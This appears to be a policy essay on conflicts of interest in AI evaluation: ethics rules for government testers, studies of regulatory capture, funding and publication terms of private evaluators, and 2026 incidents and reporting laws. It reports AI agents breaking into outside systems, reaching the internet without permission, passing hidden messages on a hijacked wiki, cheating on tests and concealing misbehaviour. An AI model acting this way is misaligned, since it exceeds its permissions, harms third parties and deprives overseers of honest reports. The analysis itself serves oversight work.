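The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* (2015) describes a long-standing worry about officials who must regulate firms that recently employed them or gave them large payments. US law addresses this through several separate rules.

Suppose that in January an engineer resigns from a private AI company and joins a federal office that tests AI models. She owns fully vested shares worth $3 million on paper.

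Section 208 of the criminal code applies first. According to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), it bars federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in official matters in which they have a financial interest. The engineer therefore cannot test her old company's new model or advise on whether its safeguards are adequate. She may also have to avoid work on a competitor's model if the result would directly and predictably affect the value of her shares, for instance by delaying the competitor's launch.

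An employee on loan from an AI company could also be barred from working on a general rule for AI developers. Section 208 covers decisions that focus on a small, identifiable class of companies, and only a few companies train frontier models. The employee could still work on a broader matter, such as teaching federal employees to use chatbots safely.

The exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded shares, so it would not help her even if she owned just a few thousand dollars' worth. Her agency could instead grant a written waiver, but the official who appointed her would have to find that her interest was not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. That would be hard to justify when she holds $3 million in shares and has a salary below $200,000. The public can request a copy of a waiver, which gives the agency another reason to be careful.

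The test is looser for temporary advisers on federal advisory committees, because the agency can decide that its need for the person's services outweighs the conflict. An agency may therefore find it easier to consult someone who owns shares in AI companies than to employ her.

The simplest solution is to sell, as Ian Hogarth did at AISI. If the government requires a sale, the engineer can ask OGE for a certificate of divestiture. This lets her postpone capital gains tax if she gets the certificate before selling and, within 60 days of the sale, puts the proceeds into permitted investments, such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. If her $3 million in shares had cost her $200,000, she would postpone about $560,000 in tax at the top federal rate of 20%, leaving other taxes aside. She would owe the tax when she sold the new investments.

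Shares in a private company are harder to sell than public ones, because the company often has to approve a sale and many employees have to wait until it arranges for investors to buy their shares. The company would then influence how soon the engineer could start the work the government hired her to do. An agency that wants such recruits should settle the terms and timing of a sale before they join.

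Even after she sells the shares, a separate rule on impartiality gives her a "covered relationship" with her former employer for one year after leaving it, as another OGE guide explains. Until the following January, she should stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless her agency authorises her to take part. The period is two years if the company gave her an unusual leaving payment of more than $10,000. The rule does not cover general policy, so once she had sold her shares in, say, March, she could help to write a safety standard for the whole industry.

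An engineer on loan is still employed by her company. Section 208 treats the financial interests of an official's current employer as her own, and does the same for any organisation with which she has an arrangement for future employment. She would therefore have to stay out of her company's affairs for the whole secondment, even if she owned no shares. The one-year wait that applies after leaving a company would not begin until she left. An engineer who resigned and sold her shares could be testing her old company's models after a year, when many secondments would be ending.

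Agencies can set their own stricter rules. *Employees Entering Government*, an archived federal ethics page, notes that some regulators forbid staff to own shares in any company they regulate, and that a few extend the ban to spouses and young children. For a body that oversees frontier developers, such a ban would be clearer than deciding case by case whether a test of one model affects another company's share price, but it would put off recruits who could not sell their shares.

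US law permanently bars a former official from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific case she worked on. She can usually still work for the company involved and advise her new colleagues behind the scenes. An official still in office has to withdraw from a company's case once she starts looking for a job there. Before that, no rule covers the hope that the company might hire her one day.

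### Two theories about future employers

Economists and political scientists have studied how the hope of a company job affects officials' decisions. One theory is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Even without a deal, an official may give a possible employer the benefit of the doubt and avoid making enemies.

The rival theory is that officials are tougher when they hope to move to industry. Companies that face a strict regulator need people who understand how the regulator works, and officials can prove their skill by winning difficult cases. Under this theory, the revolving door attracts able people to government and gives them a reason to work hard.

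Both theories could be true of the same person. Von Knebel cites findings that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, and evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. An official might spend several years building a reputation for toughness, then become more lenient when a particular job becomes a real prospect.

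### Evidence from patents, securities, banking and broadcasting

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*. They studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. They matched examiners' decisions to their later jobs and found that examiners granted patents 10 to 20% more often to the firms that later hired them.

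Two further results, taken together, are hard to explain without career incentives. They count against the possibility that firms simply hire examiners who know their field and rightly approve of their work. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them but did not, and the effect was strongest when firms were recruiting. The patents also seemed to be of lower quality, since later inventors cited them less, although citations are a rough measure of quality.

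*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally achieved tougher results than their colleagues, although there were some signs of leniency in particular subgroups. The study covered 284 cases of misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. It measured toughness by the damages collected as a share of investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

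This study covers only civil cases the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer could also help a future employer's client by advising against bringing a case, which the data would not show. The results are good evidence of how ambitious lawyers behave in court, but weaker evidence of what they do beforehand.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large collection of public CVs to track moves between US banking regulators and private employers, and compared these moves with enforcement in different states. More staff left the regulatory agencies for private jobs when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined the agencies at those times. If banks were rewarding leniency, more staff should have left when enforcement was weak.

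The banking study fits the idea that companies pay for knowledge of the rules, especially when breaking them is costly. But it compares staff flows with overall enforcement, so it cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank. Toughness can also raise an official's market value without being good for the public. Officials might also favour complicated rules because those make their knowledge more valuable.

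These three studies look mainly at where officials go next. *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (Gormley, 1979) examines where they came from, using votes at the Federal Communications Commission in the mid-1970s. Commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were somewhat more favourable to the industry, but political party predicted votes better than a broadcasting background did. With only a few commissioners, the study is limited evidence about former industry staff in general. Its result is still a reason not to treat a former employer as the main thing to know about an official.

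### Why the results differ and what they suggest for AI

The studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they first seem to. Working conditions probably explain part of the remaining difference, but this is an inference, because none of the studies set out to compare those conditions.

A patent examiner has a lot of discretion and makes many small decisions that few people ever read. An applicant can argue or appeal if she refuses an application, but usually nobody involved objects if she grants one too easily. An SEC lawyer works in front of a judge and against lawyers who can see how good she is and may later want to hire her. A poor settlement with a well-known company may also attract criticism.

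The number of possible employers also affects how much an official risks by antagonising one of them. An SEC lawyer who is hard on one company can still join one of the many law firms that did not represent it, and a bank examiner has a large industry to choose from. An official in a small field has fewer alternatives, and people in the field remember who was difficult.

Applying this to frontier AI requires inference, because the testing institutes are too new and too small for a comparable study. Two of the three conditions look closer to the patent office than to the courtroom. Testers use a lot of judgement in deciding how hard to attack a model and whether a safeguard is adequate. Much of their work stays private, even more so since CAISI stopped publishing. As at the patent office, a developer will probably challenge a damaging result but has no reason to challenge a reassuring one.

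Former testers also have few potential employers, though more than a list of frontier developers suggests. They can go to universities, security firms, private evaluators or another government, as the people who moved from the EU AI Office to AISI did. These jobs rarely pay as well as those at frontier developers.

However, developers see some of a tester's work even when the public does not. If she gets past a company's safeguards in six hours, its engineers know how good she is and may well want to hire her. The prospect of a job in industry may therefore encourage red-teamers to be tougher in their testing.

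Such an incentive is harder to see for the official who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Her judgement produces no impressive demonstration, and a strict one could delay a launch and cost the company a lot of money. If these guesses are right, a public body should worry less about former company staff attacking models and more about who signs off on the conclusions. It could leave the final decision to career officials or to people who have accepted a cooling-off period.

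An employee on loan to government fits neither theory well. She doesn't need to impress the job market, because she already has an employer, and she can't spread her risk among several companies. If she follows the recusal rules, she won't judge her own company. But she could still be biased in how she treats its competitors and in the general rules she helps write, because being strict with a rival may also serve her employer.

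Public bodies could record who worked on each evaluation, what each person recommended and where they went next. After a few years, researchers could use these records to check whether testers were more lenient toward the companies that later hired them, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. The sample would be small at first, and the names could stay confidential.

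## Private evaluators and auditors paid by AI companies

Governments that cannot hire or borrow enough specialists can also use the work of private organisations that test models for developers, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. METR runs on donations rather than payments from developers, while Apollo asks its clients for a market-rate fee. But all three need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes the results can refuse next time.

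METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks with little help. It tests models before release, reviews developers' own risk reports and investigates incidents. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people who are supposed to control it. Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, runs test environments in which developers measure how well their models can hack.

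### Who pays the evaluators

METR gets its money from foundations, pooled funds, individual donors and the UK's AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In August 2026, it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual appropriation, though donors may pay it out over several years.

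METR accepts what it describes as a significant amount of free access to developers' models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This access is worth money, and a developer could withdraw it at any time. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR also competes with developers for staff, because it needs people who understand how the newest models are trained and who might otherwise work for the companies. METR's policy on staff ties is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report.

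Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as they do in older industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out its conditions. Apollo does not take work if the pay depends on the result. It refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and any employee with a financial interest in a developer stays out of that developer's evaluation. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but a client that pays a fixed fee can still switch evaluators if it dislikes the results.

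Apollo has also received philanthropic support. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* page records a grant of $2,178,700. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. Unlike a charity, such a company can sell shares to investors, so Apollo's refusal of investments from the developers it tests now matters more.

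Irregular is the most commercial of the three. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, it raised $80 million from venture capital firms in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It does not appear to publish rules on staff ties or publication like those of the other two. Investors who paid that price presumably expect the firm to grow, and it can sell to only a few frontier developers.

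### Who can edit or block a report

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

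METR understood informally that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier for a wider study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

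The companies had no right to approve that report, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could leave the study at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. The four companies in the report all stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether any others dropped out.

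Apollo's published norms do not cover a developer's right to edit or block a report. Apollo promises not to accept work that would misrepresent its research, and it redacts sensitive information itself. Neither policy settles what happens if Apollo thinks a result should be public and the client disagrees. Any regulator that wants to rely on such a report should ask to see the contract's publication clause.

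### How a harsh evaluator could lose work

Suppose an evaluator finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model often conceals its mistakes. The developer chose this evaluator, perhaps because it seemed reasonable to deal with. The developer can delay supplying further records, dispute the report's wording and hire someone else to evaluate the next model. As with AISI, the evaluator may worry about this even if the developer never makes a threat.

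The choice of evaluator is the hardest part of this to check, because evaluators that no developer chooses have no findings to publish. A developer can also limit what an evaluator investigates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. It limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI covered the events before and after those dates in its own report.

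Evaluators have found problems with AI companies' models even though the companies control their access. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated on the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting the test to get a good score instead of doing the task. METR also noted that the model concealed some of its misbehaviour, and OpenAI allowed it to publish these findings.

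The same evaluation shows how much depends on an evaluator's judgement. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR published both figures and said that neither was a robust measurement, but an evaluator keen to please a client could have chosen one and justified the choice on technical grounds.

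Other evaluators have also published unwelcome results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio ran this test after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. In May 2025, Anthropic chose to disclose in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. When Apollo gave this advice, Anthropic could still change the model before launch.

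The best evidence on repeat work comes from a dispute over Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this", and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without other evidence.

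Anthropic planned changes to its report and kept working with METR, which evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in October and November. OpenAI also went back to METR after the June evaluation, first for the Hugging Face investigation and then for a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR and Redwood ran that test together and found several new weaknesses, and METR published a post about it. METR's list of posts up to 5 November includes no pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's other work with METR makes it hard to call this retaliation.

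What happened to METR doesn't fit the worry that one harsh report ends the relationship, but it does fit a weaker form of that worry. METR openly wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the risk report. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and was slow to object to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety.

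Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Omitting the comparisons is a greater loss, because a regulator with limited staff would want to know which of four developers monitors its agents worst, and METR was better placed than almost anyone to tell it.

METR's caution comes from its need for access rather than a fear of losing fees, since it takes none from developers. A rule about who pays evaluators would not remove that need. METR can also risk displeasing a developer more easily than most evaluators can, because it has its own funding and a reputation that would make dropping it embarrassing. A firm that depends on fees from the same few companies would lose more by displeasing them, and much less has been published about how such firms behave.

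### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor comes from Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants, picked at random, entered the new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

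Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not offer more for a better result or withhold payment for a bad one. Independent teams repeated the auditor's measurements at some of the plants soon afterward. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

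Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. A plant has little reason to clean up if its auditor will report a legal reading anyway. Once the readings were accurate, the regulator could act on them, and it had the power to punish the worst offenders heavily.

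The experiment made all the changes at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat checks, for example, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being caught could have made up the numbers without visiting the site.

### What could work with only a few AI evaluators

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge each frontier developer a levy and use the fund to pay evaluators at rates set in advance. This works even if there are only three evaluators. It would suit Apollo, which wants a market-rate fee but doesn't need the developer to pay it. METR depends on developers mainly for access, so it would benefit less unless the law also required developers to give the assigned evaluator access.

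Random assignment requires more qualified auditors than the AI field has. Suppose a regulator has five qualified evaluators and wants one to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. If only three of them know enough biology, and two of those have worked for the developer in the past year, only one is left to assign. A newly assigned evaluator would also have to learn how the developer's systems work, and the developer would have to trust it with valuable secrets. The regulator could instead choose the evaluator itself and require a change every few years. This would take the choice away from the developer, which is probably most of the benefit of random assignment.

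Repeat checks are the most promising of the three and would not need a large market. In one respect they are easier in AI than in a factory, because a developer can save the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, while smoke from a chimney is gone the next day. A testing institute such as AISI could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests and reread the evaluator's records. It would quickly find out if the evaluator had skipped a test or miscounted the results.

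It is harder to judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough. A second team can check a pollution reading because the reading has a true value, but there is no such value for how dangerous a model is. For GPT-5.6 Sol, two defensible ways of counting gave answers that differed more than twentyfold. If a second team gets past a safeguard that the first team called strong, the first team missed something, but if it finds nothing, both teams may have missed a weakness. Paying evaluators a bonus for weaknesses that another team confirms would at least reward effort, without requiring anyone to know the true level of danger.

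Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas most AI evaluations have no agreed pass mark. Even an honest evaluator therefore produces a description that someone in government has to interpret.

### Plans to license or require auditors

The most ambitious American proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan. It would have CAISI license the "independent verification organisations" that audit frontier models. Licensing would keep out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing the licence would give auditors a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on their clients.

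A developer that could choose among licensed auditors would still have a reason to choose a lenient one. To catch this, CAISI would have to check audits as well as issue licences. It might manage that with the larger budget in the draft, but its present staff could do little more than read the reports. CAISI would also be licensing firms that want to hire its staff.

Transformer reported in July 2026 that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats thought its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad. Parts of the draft could return as separate bills.

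California's legislature considered two other designs in 2025, one of them in that year's version of SB 813. Under that version, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would be better protected in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general would consider an organisation's independence from the AI industry before designating it, and could revoke the designation if the organisation lost that independence.

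A legal benefit of this kind gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it also makes an easily obtained certificate more valuable. If several organisations offered certificates, a developer could choose the least demanding, and organisations might lower their standards to win business. The attorney general's office would have to tell strict certifiers from lax ones, but it is a law office and would face the same expertise gap.

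AB 1405 was more modest. Its 2025 version would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits mandated by state law. The agency would publish information about the auditors and collect reports of misconduct from the public. Such a system mostly catches errors that outsiders can see. If an auditor were too lenient with a frontier model, the public would probably see nothing to report, although a former employee might know about it and report it.

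The promise to hire outside auditors in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 requires the least of companies. Each company presumably chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An auditor with a strong reputation might still do careful work, but a company could keep its promise by hiring a weak one.

None of these designs includes all of the Gujarat reforms. Licensing and designation address the auditor's qualifications and, in SB 813, its independence, while the Gujarat experiment kept the same auditors and changed how they got their work. A legislature could add the missing reforms to any of the three bills with a few lines that let the public body assign the auditor, pay it from a levy and have someone repeat a sample of the work.

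### When an evaluator's test causes harm

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests that Irregular ran. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, or while interacting with it, and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's working systems.

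OpenAI followed on 4 August with an update on incidents at two outside testing partners, including Irregular. Meta made a similar disclosure that week. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service.

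Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular emphasised this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues". The models had not broken out of a properly closed environment, which may be more reassuring about the models than about the evaluator. Irregular's spokesperson said that the Meta incident came from the same problem as Anthropic's and that the firm was strengthening its security.

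The developers share the responsibility. Anthropic confirms in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic had also written the test instructions. A developer that hands over a model in that state could check that the environment is closed before the test starts and monitor the records while it runs. Anthropic thoroughly reviewed more than 140,000 runs, but only after the damage had occurred.

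Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. This counts in Irregular's favour, since an evaluator that reports its own mistake may lose the client. Meta made a public statement on the same day as a press report about the incident and promised a full account once it had the facts. Most of the public information about who was at fault comes from the companies involved, all of which have a reason to blame someone else.

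Because there are so few qualified evaluators, one firm's mistake can affect several developers at once, as it did here. Public bodies have had problems too. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. METR said at the end of August that a first scan of its evaluations had found no sign of agents hacking anyone.

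Attackers also target evaluators, because developers trust them with unreleased models and confidential information. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models, and someone later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) investigated with outside consultants and believes that nobody accessed sensitive information. METR has its security tested at least once a year, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

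A licensing law could deal with some of this by requiring an evaluator to show that its test environment is secure before it receives a model without safeguards. It could also require the evaluator and the developer to report any incident separately, by a fixed deadline, to the public body and to the organisation whose systems the model entered. Neither could then wait for the other to decide how much to admit, and the public body could compare the two accounts.

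## What governments were told about the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers, and each company largely decided for itself when to tell a government. These cases are a useful test of information sharing because the news was embarrassing for the companies and many of the dates are now public.

### Dates and delays

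Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's working systems while taking a hacking test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know then whose agent it was. On 20 July OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible, and it told Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

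The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Most of the dates come from emails that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order.

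Anthropic's three incidents happened during the Irregular tests. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement. It began its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June (Australian time) | From April; exact dates unknown |
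| Company found out | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Company told a government | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Apparently 24 September | 30 July |
| Break-in to discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 85–114 days for the earliest |
| Discovery to government notice | Unknown | At least 29 days | Unknown |
| Break-in to company or government disclosure | 10 days | 97 days | 91–120 days for the earliest |

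"Unknown" means that a company may or may not have told a government. In its account, Anthropic mentions notices on 27 July to Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it had not yet reached, but it doesn't say whether it told any government.

The nine-day count in the Hugging Face column favours OpenAI because it leaves out earlier warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that around 26 May, 55 days before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team saw agents using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to similar behaviour, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July security staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. They shut it down and told the maker of its software the next day, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July.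 OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in with the security company CrowdStrike, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation (OpenAI, 2026). It also brought in METR and Redwood. Anthropic worked with Irregular and was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts. The Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

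### Nine days inside the Australian government

OpenAI emailed its notice at 2.42 am on 10 September to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it the following afternoon. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, told the Signals Directorate and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

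This was a reasonably competent response to a faulty website. But the email also contained the news that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, which mattered much more to AI policymakers than to the people who maintain the portal. On 18 September, a briefing for the minister rated the incident "low impact" and stated that it had no regulatory implications. Six days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an urgent review.

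The AI Safety Institute could have explained why the incident was unusual, but nobody had asked it. When a ministerial adviser raised this, the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, replied that his team had been focused on checking and containing the problem. The adviser gave this reason for telling the institute: "we will get asked when they were advised".

Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government did. McDonald planned to seek an agreement that the company would publish nothing without mutual consent. A public body that has suffered a break-in has its own reasons to keep quiet, so it may not warn others after a developer tells it about the breach.

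### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later, the start date Fortune reported. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning.

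OpenAI gave the investigators records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board where the agents had planned the attack. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simpler search, so it probably wasn't mainly trying to hide something.

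The investigators could not question the model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. There was far too much data for three people to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

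The researchers also agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that there is still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

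According to The Decoder, METR had outlined a much fuller investigation, which would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's fixes addressed the causes. This might take weeks or months. A company could agree to such an investigation voluntarily, but only a body with legal powers could require one.

As far as the public record shows, no government body saw even as much as METR did. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI had rules on when to alert the government and whether it had followed them. CAISI had specialists who could read the transcripts, but after its public reports stopped, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had looked at them.

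### The laws on reporting incidents

No US federal law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, as Fortune (2026) noted in September. California and the EU have reporting requirements, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
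| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, graded by type and severity | From 2 days for the worst cases to 15 | The AI Office | No separate fine |

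The American definition is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They think it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in met these conditions, and have the most doubt about the last.

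California took the same view with less hesitation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The Office later said SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is fair, since minor reports could overwhelm a small office, but a break-in by agents that had escaped their developer's control was hardly routine. Arnold and Llerena argue that an event should be reportable if it was unexpected or exposed a safety failure, because the purpose of reporting is to find out how dangerous the event was. They also point out that current state laws require little more in a report than a date and a short summary.

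Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets no number of days for reporting, though news reports sometimes present the Code's deadlines as part of it. The Code allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the Code. TNW also notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

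These duties are hard to check from outside, as the first known European report under the new enforcement powers shows. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The European Commission then said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but the Commission refused to give the date. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

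### How the laws apply to the Medicare portal

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the theft of some statistics and file names was far from catastrophic. The agent got past the portal's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The RAISE Act, once it applies, would probably not require a report of such an incident either.

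If SB 53 had covered the incident and the 15-day reporting period had started on 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had recorded it, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email to Australia. But the report would have gone to California officials. The law's text on Counsel Stack allows them to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

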